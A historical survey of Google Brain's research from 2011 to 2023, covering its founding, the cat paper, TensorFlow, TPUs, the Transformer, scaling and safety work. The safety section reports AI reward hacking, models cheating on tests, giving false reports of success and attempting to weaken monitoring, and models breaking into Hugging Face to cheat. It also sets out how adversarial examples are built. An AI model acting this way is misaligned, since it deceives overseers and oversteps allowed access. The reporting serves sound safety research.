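# Google Brain, 2011–2023: history, research and safety work

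## How Google Brain began and what it was built to do

Google Brain was Google's research group for deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started it in 2011 as a part-time experiment. The group put neural networks into many of Google's products, gave away the software it used to build those networks, and helped invent the Transformer, the design that underlies today's large language models. In April 2023, Google merged the group with DeepMind, the London AI laboratory it had bought in 2014.

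A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The units sit in layers, each feeding the next, and a "deep" network has more than a few layers. The weights are the network's parameters, which a computer sets through training. It compares the network's output with the output the designers want, works out which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, makes a small adjustment, and repeats this over many examples. When people have attached the right answer to each example ("this photograph shows a cat"), researchers call the data labelled and the training supervised.

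Neural networks were not new in 2011. Most computer scientists had given up on them in the 1990s because they worked only on toy problems. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) recalled writing an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on how to train one network on many processors at once. He thought then that using sixty-four processors instead of one might be enough to make networks useful. But networks needed about a million times more computing power than 1990 machines had, and ordinary progress in chips did not provide it until about 2008.

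### Project Marvin

*The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a history in the New York Times Magazine, gives the fullest account of the founding. Early in 2011 Dean ran into Ng in one of Google's shared kitchens. Ng, a Stanford computer science professor who consulted for Google, described Project Marvin, a neural network effort he had recently helped set up with money from Google X, the company's secretive laboratory for speculative projects. Dean had been at Google since 1999 and had worked on the core software beneath most of its services. He gave the project his "20 percent", the share of working hours Google expected employees to spend outside their main job. He soon suggested bringing in Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience, and in late spring Ng's graduate student Quoc Le arrived as the first intern.

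Accounts differ on who came up with the name "Google Brain". Lewis-Kraus credits Google engineers with the nickname and traces the earlier name, "Marvin", to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Ng claims credit for the new name. According to iNFOnews' *Andrew Ng hates paranoid androids, and other fun facts*, he disliked that the project shared a name with the depressed robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

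The group's early practical success came from labelled data, in particular recordings of speech with correct transcripts. According to Lewis-Kraus, Google's speech recognition improved more when Brain replaced part of the old system with a neural network than it had at any time in twenty years. He attributes this to Google being the first large company to devote serious computing power and staff to ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s and 1990s.

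### The cat paper

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) ran the experiment that made the group famous. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they asked whether a network could develop a face detector from images with no labels showing which ones contained faces. They took one random frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, at 200 by 200 pixels. Some retellings get this wrong. According to *Brain*, X's own page on the project, the team fed in thumbnails of cats, which would have made the problem much easier because somebody would already have sorted the images.

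In place of labels, Le and colleagues gave the network a compression task. Each stage had to turn its input x into a set of internal numbers and then rebuild x from them. Training adjusted the encoding weights W₁ and the decoding weights W₂ so as to make this quantity small, summed over all the images:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + 0.1 · Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original. The second is a penalty that grows with the activity of small groups of neighbouring units (Hⱼ marks out group j, and ε is a small constant), so the network does best when it describes each image with few active groups. The formula has no term for cats or faces. A unit can come to respond to cats because they recur in the frames and such a unit helps to summarise them.

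The network had nine layers and a billion parameters. Most networks at the time had between 1 and 10 million connections, according to Dean and Ng's 2012 Google blog post, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

Le and colleagues then showed the trained network labelled test images and searched for the single unit whose activity best separated cats from everything else. The best one was right 74.8% of the time, but answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%, because most of the test images had no cat in them. (For human faces the best unit reached 81.7% against the same baseline.) Using labels to choose the best unit also inflates the result a little, though the same search through an untrained copy of the network found nothing better than 66% for cats. More convincingly,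 when the team removed every frame in which a standard face detector found a face, the best face unit dropped to 72.5%, slightly worse than the best of 100,000 simple image filters. So the network had learned to detect faces from the frames. Dean's remark that it "basically invented the concept of a cat", which Clark quoted from the New York Times in *Google's Artificial Brain Learns to Find Cat Videos*, is generous, since the best cat unit was wrong about a quarter of the time.

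In the last test, Le and colleagues took a network that had already learned from unlabelled images and trained it further on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, to sort about 22,000 kinds of object. It classified 15.8% of images correctly, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result and under 0.005% for random guessing. The same network got 13.6% without the unlabelled stage, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from training a very large network on labels in the ordinary way. The results are less clear on an older version of ImageNet with 10,000 categories, where the network scored 19.2% with the unlabelled stage and 16.1% without it, slightly below the previous record of 16.7%. On balance, the paper is better evidence for the value of size than for learning without labels. Even the evidence for size is partly indirect, because Le and colleagues did not report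 ImageNet results for a smaller version of their network.

Google's network was also expensive. In 2013 a Stanford team led by Adam Coates built one that roughly matched it for $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost, using graphics chips that anyone could buy, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014).

Later image and speech systems mostly dropped the method. MIT Technology Review noted that most of the progress in both fields up to 2014 came from labelled data. *From neural PCA to deep unsupervised learning* (2014) offered the explanation that a network that has to rebuild its input must keep as much information about it as possible, whereas naming the object in a picture requires throwing most of that information away. Unlabelled data later became central to the group's work again, but in the form of text, where the task is to predict words.

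### Leaving Google X, and who came and went

X dates the team's move to Google's main research organisation to late 2012. Clark had reported a move that June, so it may have been gradual. Brain had fewer than ten people when it left X. By 2016 Lewis-Kraus counted more than a hundred, and the team was outgrowing its car park. People could join through the Brain Residency, a twelve-month programme for those starting out in deep learning. Google announced it in October 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Brain*.

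Ng withdrew from the group in 2012, before most of this growth and in the same year that he co-founded the online course company Coursera. The June 2012 blog post lists him as visiting faculty. In May 2014 he moved from Coursera to Baidu, the Chinese search company. EdSurge's *Coursera Co-founder Changes Course* (2014) quotes him on giving up his day-to-day responsibilities at Coursera. Many accounts conflate his departure from Google Brain with his move to Baidu. Search Engine Land's *Baidu Hires Andrew Ng, Google's Lead "Brain"*, for example, described Baidu as stealing the head of Google's deep learning project, a job Ng had given up well over a year earlier.

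Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, arrived as Ng was leaving. He had worked on neural networks since the late 1960s, including long periods when few computer scientists took them seriously, and he had originated or worked on many of the ideas Brain was using. Hinton, then in his sixties, wanted to come for only three months in the summer of 2012. Google's contract rules had no category for such a short stay, so the company hired him as an intern.

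A few months later Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin. The three had set up a company, DNNresearch, that year, and Google bought it in March 2013, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) reports that Google did not disclose the price. Hinton told Lewis-Kraus he had assumed Google wanted the company's intellectual property, but found that it wanted the three of them. He continued to spend half his time in Toronto.

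### Researchers and engineers in one group

The cat paper shows how Brain would work. Le and Ng listed Stanford as their affiliation, the other six authors listed Google, and much of the work went into software called DistBelief. The network was too big for one computer, so DistBelief split each copy across 169 machines. Five copies trained at once on different portions of the data, and each sent its updates to shared servers that held the current parameters. The copies did not wait for one another, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy. To try a new design, a researcher had to specify what each layer should compute, and DistBelief handled the communication between machines.

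As intended, working in one group let researchers quickly find out what would run at Google's scale and let engineers see which tools the research needed next. Google's products supplied the data and a reason to fund the work. The Stanford replication suggests that Google's hardware lead was smaller than it looked in 2012. Its products were probably harder to copy, because few universities have software that hundreds of millions of people talk to.

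Brain's researchers and engineers built TensorFlow, the successor to DistBelief, for their own use, and Google released it free, with its source code, on November 9, 2015. It combined ideas from DistBelief with ideas from Theano, a 2010 framework that could automatically calculate how a change in each parameter would change the error, which saves programmers from doing much of the calculus by hand. The same TensorFlow program could run on a phone, a desktop computer or a whole data centre. In his 2022 essay, Dean wrote that TensorFlow had been downloaded more than 50 million times, though this is not a count of users. PyTorch, a competing framework that came out in 2016, became popular with researchers because it made new ideas easier to express in code.

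The other large product of this way of working was a chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). It came out of a worry that neural networks had made speech recognition good enough that people might actually use it. Dean calculated what would happen if everyone spoke to an Android phone for three minutes a day, and presented the result to Google's executives in two slides. Lewis-Kraus reports that Google would have had to double or triple its computers worldwide. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) dates the projection to 2013 and gives a doubling. People did not yet use speech recognition this much, but the forecast changed an old argument inside Google. Engineers there had discussed special chips since 2006 and had always concluded that the few programs that needed them could run on spare capacity almost for free.

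The TPU's design exploits two facts about neural networks. Nearly all the work in running one is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables of numbers together, and the results can be approximate. Lewis-Kraus gives the example of a chip that computes 12 times 54 instead of 12.246 times 54.392. The core of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 small multipliers that handle 8-bit whole numbers, and at full speed it performs 92 trillion operations a second. An 8-bit multiplier can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, so many more fit on the same chip. This first TPU could only run networks that were already trained, so Google kept buying graphics chips for training. The team designed, built and deployed the TPU in data centres within 15 months, by 2015. The project involved more than Brain alone, and Dean is one of more than seventy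 authors on the paper.

Jouppi and colleagues timed the chip on six programs that represented 95% of the neural network work in Google's data centres. On average it ran them about 15 to 30 times faster than an Intel server processor and an Nvidia K80 graphics chip of the same generation, with 30 to 80 times more operations per watt. Google was testing its own chip, and some of its choices favoured it. The team ran the K80 with its faster "boost" mode off because of heat and cost, and left out a newer Nvidia design that lacked the memory error protection Google required. Most of the programs also had to answer a waiting user within a fixed time, which suits the TPU's predictable timing and leaves a graphics chip partly idle. The ratios would have been different for other workloads, but this was the work that might have required Google to double its data centres.

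Dean led the group for most of its history, at first without the title. Lewis-Kraus called him its de facto head in 2016, when he was officially a "senior fellow", and TWIML AI's *Systems and Software for Machine Learning at Scale with Jeff Dean* (2018) introduced him as head of Google Brain. Hinton also helped lead the group, as did Samy Bengio, a machine learning researcher who had been there since its early years. After Bengio resigned in April 2021, Zoubin Ghahramani took over his responsibilities and was one of the group's leaders, with Dean and Hinton, in its last years.

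## From machine translation to large language models

In 2014 Google Translate still translated short phrases using statistics from existing translations, then joined the results into a sentence. A standard neural network could not replace this system because it has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, while sentences vary in length. Three Google researchers, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, got around this limit in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) by using two networks, one to process the original sentence and one to produce the translation.

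Both networks were recurrent: they processed a sentence one word at a time and carried a list of numbers, the state, from each word to the next. The state hₜ after word xₜ depends on that word and the previous state: hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁). By the end of an English sentence, the first network's state of 8,000 numbers had to represent the whole sentence. The second network started from those numbers and wrote the French. At each step it gave every word in an 80,000-word vocabulary a probability, based on the English sentence and the French written so far. Training on 12 million sentence pairs raised the probability of the correct translations.

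Translation researchers usually score their systems with BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 100. It measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in the machine's output also appear in a human translation, and it penalizes output that is too short. A good translation that uses different words loses points, so even a professional translator would not score 100. Sutskever and colleagues scored 34.8 from English to French by combining five networks, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. A single network scored 30.6 when it read the English sentence backwards and 25.9 when it read it in the normal order. Their explanation, which they called incomplete, was that reversing the sentence puts the first English words close to the first French words, which gives training some easy connections to start from.

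In the same month, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) argued in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* that a single fixed list of numbers was a bottleneck. None of the three worked at Google. This Bengio is Yoshua, of the Université de Montréal, not Samy, who worked at Brain. One of their test sentences described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". A network with a fixed list departed from the original meaning halfway through, and its translation made the decision depend on "son état de santé", his state of health.

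Their remedy was attention, in which the reading network keeps a separate list of numbers for each source word. Before writing each new word, the second network takes a weighted average of those lists, giving the most weight to the source words most relevant at that point. This raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8 in otherwise similar networks. Sutskever and colleagues reported no trouble with long sentences despite the bottleneck, but their network was far larger and read its input in reverse.

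### Google Translate's neural system

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) combined recurrent networks and attention in a system fit for Google's public translation service. It used eight layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation, and the finished system ran on Tensor Processing Units. They also split rare words into pieces ("feud" became "fe" and "ud") so that the system could handle words that were not in its training data.

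The new system is known for making 60% fewer translation errors than the phrase-based one, but this figure comes from quality ratings rather than a count of errors. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 6, using 500 sentences per language pair from Wikipedia and news sites. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. The new system had therefore closed 87% of the gap between the old system and human translators, and Wu and colleagues reported this share as the reduction in errors. For English to Chinese, it was 58%. The test sentences were fairly simple and presented without their surrounding text.

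The team also tried training the system directly on a BLEU-like score. This raised BLEU on English–French from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings barely changed (4.46 before and 4.44 after). Wu and colleagues suspected that the extra training improved the metric but not the translations, and left it out when they tested on Google's own data.

Training one English–French model took six days on 96 graphics chips. Much of the difficulty came from the formula for the state, because the computer cannot calculate the state at word 30 until it has calculated the state at word 29, and so on back to the first word. Graphics chips are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, and this sequence leaves much of that capacity unused. Processing many sentences in parallel helps until memory runs out. Wu and colleagues let only the bottom layer read the sentence in both directions. They would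 have liked every layer to do so, but then each layer could not have started until the one below it had finished.

### The Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a model that uses attention without recurrence. In the Transformer, attention also connects the words of a sentence to one another, which researchers call self-attention. Without recurrence, the model can process all the words of a sentence at once during training, instead of one after another.

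Each word starts out as a list of 512 numbers. The network multiplies this list by three learned matrices to get three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful for this word, the key describes what information the word has to offer, and the value is the information itself. (This is only an intuition. Training sets the matrices, and nobody assigns them these meanings.) The calculation is

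Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per word. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of words. To get the score of word j for word i, the computer multiplies i's query by j's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The formula then divides every score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of each query and key. In the standard model dₖ is 64, so the scores are divided by 8. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the values for each word.

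Suppose a sentence has three words and the scaled scores for one of them are 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the words' values were the single numbers 1, 2 and 4, the result would be 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 2 + 0.090 × 4, or about 1.51. In the real model each value is a list of 64 numbers, and the same weights apply to every entry.

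Dividing by √dₖ keeps training from stalling. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so longer queries and keys tend to give larger scores. Softmax turns large scores into weights close to 0 or 1. Small changes to the parameters then have almost no effect on the output, so training makes little progress.

A single average can blur different kinds of information together, so the standard Transformer runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines the results. In one example, several heads connected the verb "making" to "more difficult" much later in the sentence, and others seemed to link "its" to the noun it referred to. The model scored 0.9 BLEU lower with one head than with the best number of heads, and quality also dropped with 32.

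Attention on its own also ignores word order: if the words of a sentence changed places, each would still get the same average. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a pattern of numbers for its position to each word's list, made from sine and cosine waves of different lengths:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512)), PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the word's place in the sentence, and 2i and 2i+1 are places in the word's list of 512 numbers. The researchers chose waves because shifting by a fixed number of words changes the pattern in a regular way, which they hoped would make relative positions easy to learn. Letting the network learn its own position patterns worked about equally well.

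The model has six layers that read the source sentence and six that write the translation. Each layer also has a small feed-forward network that processes each word separately. The layers that write the translation set the attention scores for later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. During training, the model can therefore predict every word of a known translation at once, using only the source sentence and the words before each prediction. It still has to produce new translations one word at a time, so the big gain in speed was in training.

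The larger of two Transformers scored 28.4 BLEU from English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier result. Its English-to-French score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and results table, but 41.0 in the text of the results section. Only the higher figure beats the 41.16 scored by eight of Google's 2016 networks combined. Training took 3.5 days on eight graphics chips, about a twentieth of the chip-days that the 2016 system had needed for English–French. The newer chips were more than three times as fast, so the Transformer used roughly a sixth of the computation. For German, the smaller Transformer is clearer evidence of efficiency, because it trained in 12 hours and still beat every earlier published system.

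"Attention Is All You Need" credits eight people as equal contributors, listed in random order. Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser were at Google Brain, while Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit, Llion Jones and Illia Polosukhin worked on it at Google Research. Aidan Gomez, of the University of Toronto, worked on it while at Brain. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first models, and Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the method of representing word positions. The Transformer was therefore only partly Brain's invention, and the attention mechanism it used originated outside Google.

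Self-attention compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. This hardly matters for single sentences but requires a lot of computation for whole books. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) still describes self-attention as the foundation of modern language models, though a growing number of designs combine it with methods that need less computation.

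### Larger models

A language model predicts the next word of any text, so it does not need the half of the Transformer that reads the sentence to be translated. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Google's LaMDA and PaLM all left that half out. Most later advances came from making such models larger, and Brain worked on two ways of doing so.

Shazeer had led work on one of them shortly before the Transformer. Normally every parameter takes part in processing every word, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built layers out of many small networks, called experts, and used only a few of them for each word. The output of such a mixture-of-experts layer is

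y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for the input x, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight it receives from a small gating network. The gating network scores all the experts, keeps the highest few (four, in one set of experiments) and sets the other weights to zero. The computer can then skip those experts altogether.

Without a correction, the gating network kept choosing the same experts. Those experts got more training and improved, so the network chose them even more often. In one test, the busiest expert handled almost 18 times the average load. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use, which reduced this to about 1.1 times the average and improved the model's predictions.

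"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (2017) described mixture-of-experts layers with up to 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters. A version with 68 billion parameters predicted news text better than the largest one, possibly because each expert in the largest received too little training. In English–French translation, a model with 8.7 billion parameters scored 40.56 BLEU, against 39.22 for the comparable 2016 system, with less than half the computation per word. The experts were placed between recurrent layers because the Transformer did not yet exist.

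PaLM, which Google researchers described in 2022, used all of its 540 billion parameters for every word. Training it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly 100,000 times as many as the larger Transformer of 2017 required.

PaLM was still poor at school arithmetic when it had to answer immediately. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) greatly improved its performance without further training. They put eight solved problems before each question, with the steps of each solution written out. In one problem, Roger has five tennis balls and gets two cans of three more, and the solution works through 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer. The model then tended to write out steps for the new question too. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Later models score far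 higher.

| Model | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The previous record was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on such problems and a second model to check its answers.

To test whether the steps help simply by giving the model more computation before it answers, the researchers had LaMDA write a row of dots in place of the steps. This did no better than answering directly, and neither did putting the reasoning after the answer. So the content of the steps seems to matter, as does putting them before the answer. The steps were not always reliable. Among 50 wrong answers from LaMDA, about half came with serious errors of understanding or logic. The gains also depended on the problem, and were tiny or negative on the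 easiest one-step sums.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The smallest PaLM got slightly worse with chain-of-thought prompting, and the largest improved by 39 points. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems, but scores jumped at that size. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the model's design, but PaLM later scored above chance without a major design change. If this pattern is general, tests on a small model can miss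 what a larger one will be able to do, including things its developers would want to know about in advance.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the curves become smooth when researchers use a continuous measure, such as the probability of the right answer, instead of counting fully correct answers. For example, if a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right rises steadily with size from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A graph of fully correct answers would show a sudden jump, even though accuracy on each digit rose by the same amount each time.

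Wei, Tay and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer was already improving in small models that scored near zero. But they also pointed to jumps on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds that the probability of the right option is a poor substitute for accuracy on such tests, because it can rise without the model getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. It also found that some jumps remain under continuous measures, once a model's prediction error in training falls below a certain level. Schaeffer and his co-authors had allowed for some real jumps, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)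 lists sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal workings, and concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases.

The reply is convincing for long arithmetic answers but weaker as a general account. It is also of limited use for forecasting. A smooth curve helps only if forecasters know how high it must rise before a model can do the task, and Wei, Tay and colleagues could not use the smoother measure to predict the model size at which an ability would appear.

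## Safety research: "Concrete Problems", adversarial examples and interpretability

The June 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed ways ordinary machine learning systems could do harm by accident. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley.

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. This excluded deliberate misuse, and they treated privacy, fairness and economic effects as separate subjects. Much public discussion of AI accidents at the time was about superintelligent machines, and they thought this focus encouraged needless speculation. They thought researchers would get further with problems they could already study in existing systems. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*,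 Olah (2016) called these problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

The paper's running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Its designers write the reward function, the formula that scores the results. The paper sorts its five problems by where the design went wrong.

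| What goes wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function is wrong | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that route is faster |
| The reward function is wrong | Reward hacking | Closes its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| The right measure costs too much to use often | Scalable oversight | Must tell rubbish from lost property but can rarely ask the owners |
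| The reward function is right, but learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| The reward function is right, but learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | Uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

The designers could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything it might damage. They could instead penalise all change by subtracting from the reward a measure d(sₜ, s₀) of how much the office differs from its starting state. The robot would then lose reward for every change, whoever caused it. If someone put a coffee cup on a desk, the robot would get more reward by putting it back, or by stopping people from moving things in the first place.

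A better baseline is the office as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may hurt someone. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's power to influence its surroundings, measured by an information-theoretic quantity called empowerment. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses counts for only one bit by this measure, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty could also give the robot a reason to smash the vase now, so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later.

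Reward hacking can happen even when a designer chooses a sensible measure. A designer might notice that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then pour the bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks a goal well may stop doing so once someone optimises for it. Amodei and colleagues suggested several partial remedies, such as capping the reward or planting "trip wires", loopholes that engineers monitor to see whether the system exploits them. A cap would not stop the robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes, and a capable enough system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it.

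Scalable oversight is the problem of training the robot when its ideal judge, perhaps a person who spends hours inspecting the office, can't assess every training example. Amodei and colleagues proposed showing the robot its true reward on only some episodes, or complete attempts at the task. For the rest, it would have to learn signals that are easier to obtain. For example, it might learn that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of a full inspection. If the inspector looks under the rug, hiding dirt there would then gain the robot nothing, because it would please the user without improving the inspection score.

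"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests starting with a simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the program the reward on a random 10% of episodes to test whether it learns nearly as fast as it does with all the rewards. The paper proposes this and other experiments but reports no results.

### From proposals to measurements

The following year, DeepMind researchers turned several of the problems into tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The tests were small worlds of at most 10 by 10 squares, each with a reward that the learning program could see and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In one, the program earned reward for every tomato plant that looked watered, and stepping into a bucket made all of them look watered. In another, a boat was supposed to race around a track but could earn just as much by moving back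 and forth over one marker.

Two standard programs, A2C and Rainbow, learned both tricks. They also pushed a box to where they could not move it back, and took a forbidden shortcut whenever a simulated supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues expected these failures, since neither program had a way to pursue a goal it could not observe. The tests therefore show that the problems arise easily, but they do not measure how often the problems would arise in useful systems. Leike and colleagues left out scalable oversight because it was hard to represent on a grid.

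Researchers have since measured reward hacking in large language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects the results. In one 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, a model cheated 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised the figure to 95%. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI reviewer check how Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved a set of programming problems. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer instead of working one out. Cheating also happens outside tests. The research group Transluce studied real coding sessions for false reports of success and attempts to weaken monitoring, and rated nearly 2% as severe.

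The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also cheated more on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except among Claude models, but they cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, because some models that don't cheat on standard tasks do cheat on harder versions. A more capable model could therefore cheat less on a fixed test but just as much in use, if people give it harder work.

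In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object that the original framing puts too much weight on the algorithm. They compared three of the five problems with real cases. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how drivers behaved but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could override Autopilot but relied on it too much to react. Both cars had a safeguard that worked technically but failed because of how people used it. Another case was Netflix's release of customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. That harm came from a company's decision, so it doesn't fit in a list of things a program might do wrong.

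Amodei and colleagues had partly answered this in advance. They did not present their list as a complete account of AI's harms, and they wrote that their methods would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers. This answers the Netflix case well but the Uber case less well, because oversight depends on whether the people who could check a system do so.

Raji and Dobbe did not examine reward hacking, but a recent case supports both sides. Rogero describes how OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months in 2026, until a crash alerted the company. OpenAI closed the loopholes and continued the training. Soon afterwards the models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. "Concrete Problems" describes this kind of cheating well but does little to address a company's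 decision to continue training.

### Adversarial examples

Google researchers had been studying a related weakness since 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify every image they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that made the network give it a wrong label of their choice. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. When they trained a car detector on top of the network from the cat paper, it also failed to recognise cars in slightly altered images.

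Random changes to an image do far less damage than deliberate ones. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% when random noise had made the digits hardly readable, but deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks they were not made for. Images made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a smaller network, where stronger random noise caused no errors. An attacker might therefore not need access to the target network.

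Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much faster recipe. The altered image is

x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the network's error on the image x. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the error rises as that pixel's value rises. Training uses similar rates to adjust the parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed and the image changes. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so each pixel moves by the small amount ε in whichever direction makes the error larger.

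Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Raising every input that has a positive weight by 0.01, and lowering every other input by the same amount, adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per input to the unit's total, or 1 altogether. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out and the total would typically move by only about 0.03.

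With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a larger version of the network on both ordinary and altered digits. Its error rate was 17.9% on altered digits, and its error rate on ordinary digits fell from 1.14% to 0.78%. The network was still highly confident when it misclassified an altered digit.

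Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the weighted sum in the example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks tested behaved less like a weighted sum in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This evidence points the other way, so the earlier explanation of why the recipe works is at best incomplete.

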